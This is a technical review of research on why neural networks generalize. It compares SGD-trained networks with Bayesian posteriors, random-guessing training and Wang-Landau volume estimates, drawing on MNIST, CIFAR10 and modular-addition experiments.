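The prior over functions can explain what a trained network does only if training tends to find functions with large volumes. Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume this when they applied their PAC-Bayes bound to networks trained with SGD. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues tested it by estimating P_SGD(f|S) and P_B(f|S) for the same networks and data.

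### Counting what training finds

To estimate P_SGD(f|S), Mingard and colleagues trained the same network from scratch, typically between 10,000 and a million times. Each run started from new random weights and stopped after the first epoch in which the network classified every training example correctly. They discarded runs that never reached this point. For the rest, they recorded the labels the network gave to a fixed set of 100 test images. All the tasks had two classes, so each function is a string of 100 binary digits. The estimate of a function's probability is the share of runs that produced its string. They used the correct test labels only afterwards, to count each function's errors.

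There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ such strings, so counting works only if a few of them come up repeatedly. Doubling the number of test images would roughly square the number of runs needed, which is why the test sets are so small.

The main network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, and learned to tell even from odd digits using 10,000 MNIST images. The researchers also trained small convolutional networks on two groups of clothing from fashion-MNIST, an LSTM on 45,000 positive and negative film reviews, and a fully connected network on 301 examples from an ionosphere dataset. The last two tasks had 50 test examples each.

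### The Gaussian process estimate

Drawing random networks until one fits 10,000 images would take far too long, so the group used the Gaussian process approximation, which treats the network's outputs as jointly normal. If we fix some of the values in a joint normal distribution, a standard formula gives the distribution of the rest.

In an example with one training image and one test image, the two outputs each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If the training output has to be 1, the test output has mean 0.9 and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so it is positive with a probability of about 98%. With 10,000 training images, the same calculation needs large matrices. The group drew 100 test outputs at a time from the resulting distribution, kept only their signs, and counted how often each string of signs appeared.

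This method matches training with squared error, where the labels are targets of 1 and −1. The posterior defined earlier is slightly different because it only requires the training outputs to have the right signs. If we know only that the training output in the example is positive, the test output has an 86% probability of being positive, rather than 98%.

For networks trained with cross-entropy, the group did use the sign-only posterior, which has no exact formula, so they estimated it with expectation propagation. This method replaces the true posterior with a normal distribution and tends to give probabilities that are too low. To compensate, they multiplied each task's estimates by a constant, which was 3.59 for MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the film reviews. The corrected estimates can show whether SGD and the posterior favor the same functions, but not whether their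 probabilities match in absolute size.

### Even and odd digits

The cleanest comparison uses squared error on MNIST, with a million SGD runs and a million draws from the Gaussian process. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the draws. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both distributions. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, adds that a single function with one error made up about half the probability in each.

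For these common functions, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average probability of a function that fits the training data is about 10⁻³⁰. Only about one function in 10²⁵ makes three errors or fewer, yet these functions dominate both samples. To estimate the posterior probability of other functions, Mingard and colleagues took the correct test labels and flipped a chosen number of them at random. The probability fell roughly exponentially with the number of errors, fast enough to outweigh the increase in the number of such functions. Functions with more errors also had a higher critical sample ratio, a measure of complexity, so on this task the probable functions were both accurate and simple.

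The other comparisons that used squared error varied more. The last two columns give the share of each distribution that falls on functions found in both samples.

| Network, data and optimizer | Error after training | Error of the posterior | Shared functions: training | Shared functions: posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Convolutional, fashion-MNIST, SGD | 2.01% | 2.00% | over 99% | over 99% |
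| LSTM, film reviews, Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Fully connected, ionosphere, Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Fully connected, MNIST with 20% random training labels, SGD | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

On fashion-MNIST, both methods found the same single function more than 99% of the time. The overlap for the LSTM was low partly because the group could complete only 2,200 training runs.

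### What the optimizer adds

The posterior does not depend on the training method, so any difference between methods must come from training itself. With cross-entropy and batches of 128 images, the average error on the MNIST task was 2.63% for Adagrad, 2.20% for Adam, 1.23% for Adadelta and 1.02% for RMSprop (all variants of SGD that adapt the step size). For all four, the probabilities of finding each function still correlated well with the posterior.

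Batch size had an effect of similar magnitude. With Adam, the error rose from 1.13% for batches of 32 to 2.67% for batches of 512, and quadrupling the learning rate lowered the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%. With squared error, by contrast, larger batches generalized better. Training for another 64 epochs after the network had fit the data lowered Adam's error from 2.20% to about 1.7% and moved the probabilities closer to the posterior.

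Changing the architecture, by contrast, altered both the distribution of functions found by training and the posterior. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, lowered a convolutional network's error on fashion-MNIST from 2.25% to 1.96%. The probability of the most accurate function rose in both distributions.

Mingard and colleagues use these results to separate two questions: why overparameterized networks generalize at all, and how to make them generalize better. An error of 1% instead of 2.6% matters a great deal in practice, but the differences between optimizers are small compared with the gap between any of them and an unbiased learner, which would get about half the test images wrong. Mingard and colleagues claim that volume accounts for most of the drop in error from 50% to 2%, and that the optimizer accounts for some of the rest.

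### Why training might follow volume

SGD follows the slope of the loss, so it is not obvious why it should behave like random sampling. The group's heuristic explanation is that each function has a basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training ends on that function, and that a function with a larger volume will usually have a larger basin. This relation can be loose if the volumes differ enough. If one function has 10¹⁰ times the volume of another, SGD could be biased toward the smaller one by a factor of a thousand and still find the larger one ten million times as often. If the volumes differed only by a factor of five, the same bias would make SGD find the smaller one more often.

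If this explanation is right, the match should weaken when volumes are more equal. Random training labels flatten the posterior, and in the last row of the table SGD did find many functions that rarely appear in samples from the posterior.

There is also a proof for linear regression. Gradient descent changes only the combinations of weights that affect the training outputs and leaves the others at their random starting values. The trained weights therefore have exactly the same distribution as weights drawn at random and kept only if they fit the training data. A very wide network whose hidden layers barely move during training behaves like a linear model in its last layer, so some agreement with the Gaussian process is expected for such networks. The experiments extend this to networks of ordinary width and to step sizes used in practice.

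### How much the agreement proves

Two accurate classifiers will agree on most images however they work internally, and they tend to make mistakes on the same hard ones. Some of the overlap between SGD and the posterior would therefore appear between any two good learners. Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. The kernel's average error was 1.69%, between those of the Gaussian process and SGD. Yet ten million samples from it never produced the functions that about a third of the SGD runs found. Similar accuracy therefore does not guarantee a match like the one between SGD and the posterior.

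The 913 shared functions also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. The group found that the network misclassifies different images almost independently, so the probability of getting two particular images wrong is close to the product of the separate probabilities. If so, 100 error probabilities, one per image, determine the whole distribution, and most are close to zero. Agreement about a few difficult images would then make hundreds of functions agree.

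Independence does help with another weakness, which is that functions defined on only 100 images are coarse. The group replies that a second, separate test set gave similar results, and that one could estimate the probabilities for larger sets by multiplying those for smaller ones. However, they checked the multiplication only for functions common enough for them to count. Both checks could miss regularities that appear only across many images or on unusual inputs.

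There is hardly any evidence about rare functions. A million runs cannot measure a probability far below one in a million, and agreement on a few dozen common functions is weak evidence about which of two rare ones SGD is more likely to find. The group conjectures that P_SGD falls off exponentially, as the posterior does. The limited data suggest that SGD finds rare functions more often than the posterior predicts. About 2.3% of the SGD runs ended on functions that were not in the posterior sample, while 0.04% of the posterior sample consisted of functions that no SGD run found.

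A remaining weakness is that the Gaussian process only approximates a random network of finite width. For the small network with seven Boolean inputs, the group could sample random weights directly, and the resulting probabilities again correlated with those of SGD. However, SGD with cross-entropy found the most likely functions about twice as often as random sampling did. In the same test, expectation propagation badly underestimated the probabilities of more complex functions, so it may have caused some of the mismatch in the cross-entropy experiments.

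Despite these weaknesses, the experiments show that the prior and the training data are enough for good generalization on this task, at least in the wide limit. The Gaussian process reached an error of 1.61% without gradient descent, and this result does not depend on the correlation.

### Where the match fails

Mingard's thesis returns to the question in a section titled "Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Depends on the neural network", which reports previously unpublished experiments on harder cases. In one, a two-layer convolutional network with pooling learned a two-class version of CIFAR10. The trained networks and the Gaussian process scored 85.3% and 83.9%. (The thesis labels these figures as errors, but errors that high would be far worse than guessing on two classes, so they must be accuracies.)

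Despite the similar scores, the probabilities of individual functions correlated much less than on MNIST. The two methods were also right about different images. The Gaussian process misclassified two images about 75% of the time, while the trained networks misclassified them about 5% of the time. This cannot be because training exaggerated the posterior's biases, as it seemed to in most of the earlier mismatches, since that would have made the networks more likely to get these two images wrong. Mingard concludes that the optimizer had learned features that the prior does not capture, and that P(f) is not enough to understand generalization.

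In almost any network, all the layers except the last form a feature map, and the last layer takes weighted sums of the map's outputs, which are called features. Mingard defines feature learning as any change in the feature map during training. If the map doesn't change, the network keeps the random features it started with and learns only the weights of the last layer. This is no disadvantage in the infinitely wide networks that the Gaussian process describes, because they have enough random features for any purpose.

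A five-layer convolutional network on the full MNIST dataset shows the difference between random and learned features at finite width. With the feature map frozen at its random initialization, the last layer needed about 1,000 features to fit all the training images, and the network then classified about 95% of the test images correctly. When all the layers were trained, 20 features were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on both the training and test sets. Even at a width of 1,000, where random features could fit the data, learned features generalized better.

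Networks whose features change more do not always generalize better. In *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*, Göring, London and colleagues argue that existing theories mainly measure how strongly a network learns features, not how good those features are. They note that networks can outperform fixed-feature methods by orders of magnitude on some tasks, and argue that these theories do not explain why.

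The CIFAR10 result compares trained networks of finite width with an infinitely wide random one, so it does not quite show that SGD departs from sampling functions by volume. Random finite networks that fit the data could also have hidden layers suited to the task, because networks with suitable features fit more easily. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference between the Gaussian process and the finite network's true posterior. Separating this difference from any effect of SGD requires sampling random networks of the same size as the trained ones.

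### Training can beat a weak prior

Another experiment in the thesis separates poor agreement from feature learning. Mingard trained five-layer tanh networks on MNIST from increasingly large random weights, as in the work on the chaotic regime. With σ = 1, trained networks and the posterior both had errors below 0.3%. With σ = 5, a single draw from the posterior got 41.0% of the images wrong on average, while a trained network got 9.81% wrong.

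This can be explained without assuming that the networks learn new features. As σ grows, the outputs in the posterior scatter more widely around their mean. Suppose the mean output for an image is 0.3, on the correct side of zero, and the standard deviation is 1. A single draw then has the right sign only 62% of the time, but the average of many draws almost always does. On MNIST, a majority vote over the posterior had an error of about 10%, and the trained networks gave nearly the same predictions as this vote. Mingard suggests that training strengthens the main patterns in the data much faster than the rest, until the random scatter from the starting weights hardly matters.

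Training can therefore generalize far better than a typical random network that fits the same data, though with noisy labels it generalized far worse. In both cases the posterior was spread over very many functions, and according to the heuristic argument, this is when volume has the least influence.

### Whether training forgets where it started

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* approaches the problem from the other end, by changing the starting weights and measuring how much of the change survives in the trained network. Its measure, initialization memory, is

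memory = max A(σ) − min A(σ)

where A(σ) is the average test accuracy of networks whose initial weights have scale σ, and the maximum and minimum run over all the scales tested. The main experiments trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR10 at 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5, with ten random starts for each, five optimizers and five batch sizes. The accuracy is that of the network at the point in training where it did best on a separate validation set.

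The memory, measured as the drop in accuracy described earlier, is about 26.5 percentage points for SGD at a low learning rate. The table shows how it varies with the training method.

| Optimizer and learning rate | Memory, batches of 16 | Memory, batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, 0.01, with a penalty on large weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
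| Adam, 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

The standard SGD recipe with weight decay had zero memory and the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%. Deeper networks, with 56 and 110 layers, showed similar spreads under SGD with a low learning rate, but for a different reason. At large scales, they increasingly failed to fit even the training data.

The paper explains the pattern with a network of two weights, a and b, which computes abx. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps a² − b² constant. If the target is y = x, training from a = b = 0.1 ends at a = b = 1, while training from a = 3, b = 0 ends near a = 3.02, b = 0.33. Both fit perfectly, but the final weights depend on the initial ones. Larger steps, noise from small batches and penalties on large weights all change a² − b², at different speeds. For plain SGD, the paper proposes that how much the influence of the initial weights fades depends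 on the number of steps times the square of the learning rate, divided by the batch size. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001, this value is 0.0007 after 300 epochs and only 0.012 after 5,000, which would explain why longer training did not help. With batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, it reaches 4.7. The formulas come from linear networks, and the paper treats them as a guide to the experiments, not as a theorem about ResNets.

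The paper concludes from these results that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from explicit or implicit regularization accumulated during training, not from the parameter-function map at initialization. The memory measurements don't fully support this conclusion. In a network with batch normalization, the scale of the weights hardly affects P(f), so a method that sampled functions exactly in proportion to volume would have almost no memory. A memory of 26.5 points is therefore good evidence that SGD at a low learning rate does not sample this way. But a memory of zero would not show that training had erased the architecture's bias, because networks at every starting scale share that bias.

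Batch normalization also offers a simple explanation for why the starting scale of the weights has a lasting effect under SGD. Multiplying the weights before a normalization layer by 25 leaves the output unchanged but makes the gradient 25 times smaller, so each SGD step changes the weights by 1/625 as much relative to their size. A network that starts at the top of the range of scales may barely change its features before it fits the data. Adam's step size depends little on the size of the gradient, so its relative steps shrink by a factor of only about 25. With Adam, most of the effect of the starting scale disappeared without any penalty on large weights, so removing that effect does not require explicit regularization.

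## Training by random guessing instead of gradient descent

Unlike the Gaussian process, guess and check can use random networks of the same size as the trained ones, so any difference in accuracy between the two groups must come from training. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used it in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, where they concluded that generalization does not need gradient descent and proposed the volume hypothesis. Three other groups have since tested that conclusion, with conflicting results.

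### Guessing on two classes of images

Chiang and colleagues used a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network, with a little over 10,000 weights to separate two classes of images from MNIST or CIFAR10. They used between 2 and 32 training images. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeated this until a network classified all the training images correctly. Some settings of the weights fit the training images but misclassify all 10,000 test images, so fitting such a small training set does not guarantee that a network of this size will generalize. Yet the networks found by guessing did about as well on test images as those trained with SGD, and much better than linear models.

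This match holds between networks with similar training loss. Once a network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its weights lowers the cross-entropy loss without changing any predicted label. For example, if the correct class's output leads by 1, the loss is 0.31, and multiplying the outputs by ten reduces it to 0.00005. The group therefore rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size before computing the loss, sorted the networks into bins by this normalized loss, and compared the two methods within each bin. In slides on the work, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most guessed networks have high losses.

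This is a large concession, because the volume hypothesis is about all the weight settings that fit the training data, and most of that volume has a high normalized loss. If the low-loss networks generalize best and are rare, then SGD contributes by finding them.

Guessing was too slow for larger training sets and more classes, so the group used other gradient-free methods, such as pattern search, which changes one weight at a time. These methods also generalized about as well as SGD. The group notes in its slides that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis. A search that improves a network step by step can have its own bias, so it may not find functions in proportion to their volume.

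### A better start for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found a problem with the starting weights. With each method, they collected 2,000 networks that fit 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When the weights started between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, the networks found by SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on the test images, and those found by guessing averaged 82.8%.

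These starting weights are much larger than usual. This doesn't affect guessing, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change any labels in a ReLU network without bias terms. But SGD does worse, because large weights produce large outputs. The loss and its gradient almost vanish as soon as every label is right, so training practically stops while the decision boundary is still close to some of the training images. With Kaiming initialization, the standard method of scaling the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%, while the result for guessing did not change.

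Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fit the training set. Test accuracy rose in almost every case, and the results were similar to those of SGD from an ordinary initialization. They conclude that the networks SGD finds occupy only a small part of the volume of parameter space that fits the training set.

After a single epoch from a good starting point, the SGD networks had about the same range of normalized losses as the guessed networks, but they were still more accurate within each loss bin.

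Even so, guessing did far better than chance. An unbiased learner would get 50% of the test images right. Random networks that fit 16 images got 83% right and SGD got 96%, so guessing achieved 33 of the 46 percentage points that SGD gains over chance. Volume explains much of SGD's generalization here, but not why its error rate is 4% instead of 17%.

### How wider and deeper networks change the comparison

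Chiang and colleagues reported that guessed networks improve as they get wider, which would suggest that good solutions take up more volume. Peleg and Hein attribute this result to how the group normalized the loss. The group divided by the size of the weights to remove the effect of scale, measuring size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This norm can overstate a layer's effect, especially in wide layers. For example, a layer that passes 100 signals on unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 10, although it does not stretch its input. Loss bins for different widths are therefore not comparable.

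Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how fast the output can change with the image, using the steepest slope at any training or test image. With this normalization the trend reversed, and wider guessed networks did worse within a bin. Because the result depended on the normalization, they based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which doesn't require normalization.

The experiments used LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, with up to 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR10. In all three architectures, wider networks trained with SGD clearly performed better than narrower ones. Networks found by random guessing performed nearly the same at every width, and the probability that a random network fits the training set also stayed nearly the same. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD, which found networks whose decision boundaries were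 farther from the training images.

Narrow networks could generalize well. When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest LeNet on 400 images, it learned weights that fit the data and had much better test accuracy than those it learned from fewer images. Those weights also fit any small subset of the 400 images, but SGD did not find weights as good using only that subset.

Adding layers always made guessing worse and made SGD worse or left it unchanged, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect to the architecture. They also found that random deep networks were less likely to fit the training set, and take this as a sign that these networks compute more complex functions. Another possible reason is that random ReLU networks tend toward constant functions as they get deeper, and a constant function cannot fit a training set with two classes.

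### Why guessing becomes infeasible

Random guessing takes 1/P(S) draws on average, where P(S) is the probability that a random network fits the training set S. Each new training example multiplies P(S) by the probability that a random network that fits the earlier examples also gets the new one right. On average, this probability is the test accuracy of such networks. If it stays at 80%, each new example makes the search 1.25 times as long, and another 100 examples make it about five billion times as long.

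With ten classes the problem starts earlier, because accuracy begins near 10%. In an experiment described below, random networks that fit 30 MNIST images had a test accuracy of 28.5%. If accuracy was no higher with fewer images, guess and check would need at least 2 × 10¹⁶ draws to fit all 30. At 600 images accuracy was 75.0%. Even if it were that high all the way from 300 to 600 images, fitting the additional 300 would multiply the number of draws by at least 3 × 10³⁷.

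Networks that generalize better take fewer guesses to train, but the number needed still grows exponentially with the size of the training set unless accuracy is 100%. To study larger training sets, researchers have to measure the volume of the fitting region without relying on random guesses to land in it.

### The Wang-Landau algorithm

Physicists face a similar problem when they count the arrangements of a material that have a given energy, because some energies are too rare to find by random sampling. Wang and Landau's 2001 algorithm estimates these counts with a random walk that is gradually steered away from common energies.

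For a network, the quantity of interest is the density of states g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. If each of N weights is either −1 or 1, there are 2^N settings, and the values of g add up to 2^N. Pakman and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), and choose a factor f, usually e, or about 2.718.
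2. Propose a small random change to the weights, such as flipping a few signs, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by f, and add one to the count of visits to that pair.
5. When the visits are spread almost evenly over the pairs (for instance, when the least visited has at least 80% of the average), reset the counts, replace f by its square root, and continue from step 2. Stop when f is very close to 1.

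Suppose a million weight settings give one pair of accuracies and a single setting gives another. An ordinary random walk would be at the rare pair for about one step in a million. A walk that used correct estimates of g would accept every proposed move to the rare pair but only one in a million proposed moves back, so it would visit both pairs equally often.

The walk corrects its estimates as it goes. Each visit to the common pair multiplies that pair's estimate by e, which makes the walk less likely to return. After 14 more visits to the common pair than to the rare one, the ratio of their estimates is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is already close to the true ratio. Because each visit multiplies an estimate, the method can measure volumes that differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. The first rounds give only rough values because each visit changes an estimate by a factor of about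 2.7, and later rounds refine them with smaller factors.

The result gives the ratios between volumes. To test the volume hypothesis, one looks only at networks that fit the training set, finds which test accuracy has the largest g, and compares it with the accuracy gradient descent reaches.

### Estimates that favor the hypothesis

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, applied the method to networks with continuous weights. They treated the weights as the positions of atoms and the training loss as energy, so entropy is the logarithm of volume in weight space. An earlier paper, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), used the Wang-Landau algorithm on a small network that classifies points on a spiral and found that entropy favored generalization.

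For larger networks, changing one weight at a time is too slow, so Yang and colleagues treated the weights as atoms and simulated the motion of all of them at once. They also kept each weight between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the width of the network, because otherwise the volume would be infinite. They report that the results stayed qualitatively the same under reasonable changes to this range.

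The researchers compared the most common test performance at each level of training loss with that of SGD at the same level. For the two-color spiral, they used the average over the volume instead of the most common value. They tuned SGD's learning rate and batch size and averaged over 40 to 200 runs.

| Task | Training examples | Adjustable weights | Typical network compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
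| Points on a two-color spiral | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | much more accurate |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | lower test loss |
| MNIST | 250 | 362 | more accurate |
| CIFAR10 | 2,500 | 43,604 | more accurate |
| Electronic property of polymers | about 450 | 38,501 | slightly better or about equal |

On MNIST, at a training loss of about 0.04, the typical network had a test accuracy of about 76%, compared with 68% for networks trained by SGD. The group checked this with a separate simulation in which the weights moved randomly at a low temperature. Test accuracy slowly rose toward 76%. It also rose when they counted only moments with a loss between 0.040 and 0.041, so the gain did not come just from a falling training loss.

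The volume hypothesis requires only that typical networks generalize well, but in these results they usually generalized better than trained ones. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports an even larger advantage in networks that fit their training data long before they generalize.

The advantage was smaller in wider networks. On a regression task with 250 points on a spiral, it shrank as the width of the two hidden layers rose from 30 units, and it was gone at 1,000. (The trained networks here used Adam, because SGD did much worse.) The house price, MNIST and polymer tasks showed a similar trend. These results agree with Peleg and Hein's more than the two papers' opposite conclusions suggest. If SGD improves with width while random networks stay about the same, SGD will compare worst with random networks when both are narrow, and the MNIST network in the table has only 362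 weights.

### Counting networks with binary weights

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data could explain the conflict, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images and Yang and colleagues usually used hundreds or more. Pakman's group trained networks to recognize all ten classes of MNIST or fashion-MNIST from 30, 300 or 600 images, and restricted every weight to −1 or 1 so that they could count weight settings.

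The base model has one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and ten outputs, for a total of 75,958 weights. A deeper model has a second convolutional layer, and a wider one has 128 hidden units and twice as many weights. The walk flipped three to nine weights at a time. The network could make up to five mistakes on the training set, and its test accuracy had to stay within a window about ten percentage points wide around the peak.

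To speed up the search, the group divided this window into overlapping parts, each with its own random walk, and let neighboring walks exchange networks. Even so, each walk took between 412 million and 969 million steps for the larger training sets. The slowest experiment ran for 645 hours, almost four weeks.

For comparison, they trained the same networks with a version of gradient descent adapted to binary weights. It keeps a real-valued copy of each weight, adjusts the copy in small steps, and uses only the copy's sign to compute outputs. They ran it both on the whole training set at once ("gradient descent" below) and on small batches (SGD).

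For the base model on MNIST, the typical random network that fit 30 images had a test accuracy of 28.5%, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 300 images the figures were 66.6% and 83.2%, and with 600 they were 75.0% and 88.5%. The next table gives gradient descent's lead over random networks, in percentage points, for all the models.

| Data and model | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
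|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The lead shrank in every row between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, it grew for the deeper model on MNIST, and for SGD it grew in three of the six rows, by about one point or less. Some of this may be noise, since the accuracy of trained networks varied by several points between runs.

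Full-batch gradient descent did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The advantage over random networks therefore does not depend on the noise from small batches, which many explanations of SGD's bias rely on.

### How much volume explains at 600 images

Guessing labels at random would give 10% accuracy. Random networks of the base model improved on this by 38% as much as gradient descent did on 30 MNIST images, 77% as much on 300 and 83% as much on 600. By this measure, volume accounts for most of the generalization once there are a few hundred images.

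The ratio of random networks' test errors to gradient descent's rose with more data on MNIST. Random networks of the base model made 1.7 times as many errors with 30 training images, 2.0 times as many with 300, and 2.2 times as many with 600. Gradient descent's lead in percentage points of accuracy shrank partly because both methods were approaching 100%. Random networks that fit 600 MNIST images were also less accurate than networks trained on 300. On fashion-MNIST, the error ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

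Any prediction about whether the two methods would eventually match is an extrapolation from three training-set sizes, the largest of which is 1% of the full MNIST training set of 60,000 images.

Binary weights also limit what the experiment can show about ordinary networks. Buzaglo and colleagues' redundancy argument relies on zero weights to switch off spare units. A network whose weights are all −1 or 1 has no zeros, so spare units leave the output unchanged only if their effects cancel. This may give simple functions less extra volume than they have in ordinary networks. Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate geometric effects that are hard to observe otherwise, not to model large-scale training.

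### Whether the amount of data settles the dispute

The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues used 250 MNIST images and found that typical networks beat SGD by eight points. Pakman and colleagues used 300 and found that SGD beat typical networks by 6.5 to 14.9 points, depending on the model. Typical networks also beat SGD on the two-color spiral with only 40 training points, although that task has just two inputs.

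Network size is one likely reason. Yang and colleagues' convolutional network had 362 weights, barely more than the number of training images, while the smallest network in the binary experiments had 75,958. In narrow networks, Yang and colleagues found the largest advantage for typical networks, and Peleg and Hein found that SGD missed good solutions.

The two groups also defined a good fit differently. Pakman and colleagues counted every network that labels all the training images correctly. With ten classes, a network can label an image correctly while giving that label a probability of just over 10%. Yang and colleagues compared networks with equal training loss, and a loss of 0.04 corresponds to a typical probability of about 96% for the correct label. They also limited the size of the weights, so a network could not reach that loss just by scaling up its outputs.

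This resembles the original comparison within bins of normalized loss. It excludes any advantage SGD gets from reaching a lower loss than most networks that fit the training data. A trained network could therefore be better than a typical network that fits the data, but no better than a typical network with the same low loss. Peleg and Hein's result after one epoch shows that a difference can remain at equal loss, but they tested this only with very few images.

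The effect of width on random networks is also unsettled. Peleg and Hein found almost no effect. In the binary networks, doubling the hidden layer raised the accuracy of random networks by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five of six cases and lowered it by 0.1 in the sixth. Pakman and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Peleg and Hein to the particular networks and datasets. Alexander and colleagues proved that guessing gets worse with width in matrix factorization.

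### Whether volume effects follow from simplicity bias

Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. They object that "good solutions have more volume" is either circular or poorly defined, because the training set does not determine which solutions are good. In the two-input example, the same volumes led to a good prediction if the true rule was OR and a bad one if it was "x1 and not x2". Simplicity bias, by contrast, depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the weights.

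They connect the two ideas through the counting argument that Buzaglo and colleagues use, in which guess and check generalizes well if the true function has a large enough prior probability. Berchenko, one of the group, had already argued in *Simplicity bias in overparameterized machine learning* (2024) that the optimizer affects training but does not drive simplicity bias.

The objection to the definition is sound, but simplicity bias can be defined without the true rule only because it does not by itself imply good generalization. The counting argument requires the true function to be probable rather than simple. The volume hypothesis therefore follows from simplicity bias together with an assumption about the task.

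The binary experiments do not test the part about simplicity, because the algorithm records only how many images a network classifies correctly. Pakman and colleagues interpret the sharper peak in test accuracy with more data as volume concentrating on fewer functions, but a sharp peak can occur without simplicity bias. If every labeling of the 10,000 test images were equally likely, accuracy would also peak sharply, though around 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

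The position of the peak is more informative, because an accuracy of 75% after 600 images means that the prior favors labelings that resemble the true one, which an unbiased prior would not do. But it does not show that those labelings have shorter descriptions than the others that fit. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that a simpler theory of the data occupies fewer neurons and leaves the rest free to vary, but they did not measure complexity either. The closest evidence is still the seven-input experiment by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, which included a measure of complexity.

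## Volumes of general and memorizing solutions

It is hard to tell whether an accurate image classifier has learned something general or a large collection of special cases. The difference is easier to see in modular addition. In addition modulo 67, the answer is the remainder after dividing x + y by 67, so 40 + 30 gives 3. With x and y each running from 0 to 66, there are 4,489 pairs to add. A network can store each answer separately or learn a rule that covers them all. Transformers that learn the rule typically turn each number into a rotation and combine the two rotations. A full circle is 67 steps, so going past the starting point has the same effect as subtracting 67.

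Suppose training uses only half of the sums. A network that has only memorized those answers gets about 1.5% of the others right, which is chance with 67 possible answers, while a network that has learned the rule gets them all right. Ordinary training on this task often produces memorization first and the rule later, a pattern called grokking. The network stays near chance on the other half long after it has fit the training half, then abruptly generalizes. The same network can therefore have memorizing and general solutions with similar training loss, so researchers can compare how much weight space each kind fills.

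### Entropy at equal training loss

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, by the four researchers whose molecular simulations had favored the volume hypothesis, made this comparison for a one-layer transformer with hundreds of thousands of weights. It used three rules of increasing difficulty: x + y, x² + y and x³ + xy² + y, all modulo 67.

As before, they used a molecular version of the Wang-Landau method to estimate entropy, the logarithm of volume, this time for every combination of training loss and test accuracy. Reflecting walls kept each layer's weights within the range that normal training reaches. An entropy difference of 100 means one region is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, times as large as another. The map for x + y took about 6,000 GPU hours.

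For the first two rules, most of the volume at low training loss belonged to networks that generalize well. Training with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, followed an L-shaped path across the map, with the loss falling while test accuracy stayed low and accuracy rising only later. During this delay, the trained network was in a much smaller region than the one occupied by general solutions with the same loss. The difference was especially clear for x² + y, where the delay is longer. The group bases its argument on the shape of the map, not on a particular ratio of volumes.

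Counting shows roughly how strong the preference must be. A network that fits the training half can fill in the other half of the table in about 10⁴¹⁰⁰ ways, and only one is entirely correct. If typical networks that fit the data generalize, the correct table and those close to it must have more volume than all the others combined. On average, they must then have vastly more volume per table than the other tables.

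Networks that store all 4,489 answers separately are unlikely to account for this extra volume, because they would need about as many precise weights for the correct table as for a wrong one. Most of the difference must therefore come from networks that exploit the table's regularity. The group again attributes the extra volume to redundancy. They cite earlier work that found general solutions in sparse parts of a network and memorizing ones in dense parts, but the entropy map does not show how many neurons a solution uses.

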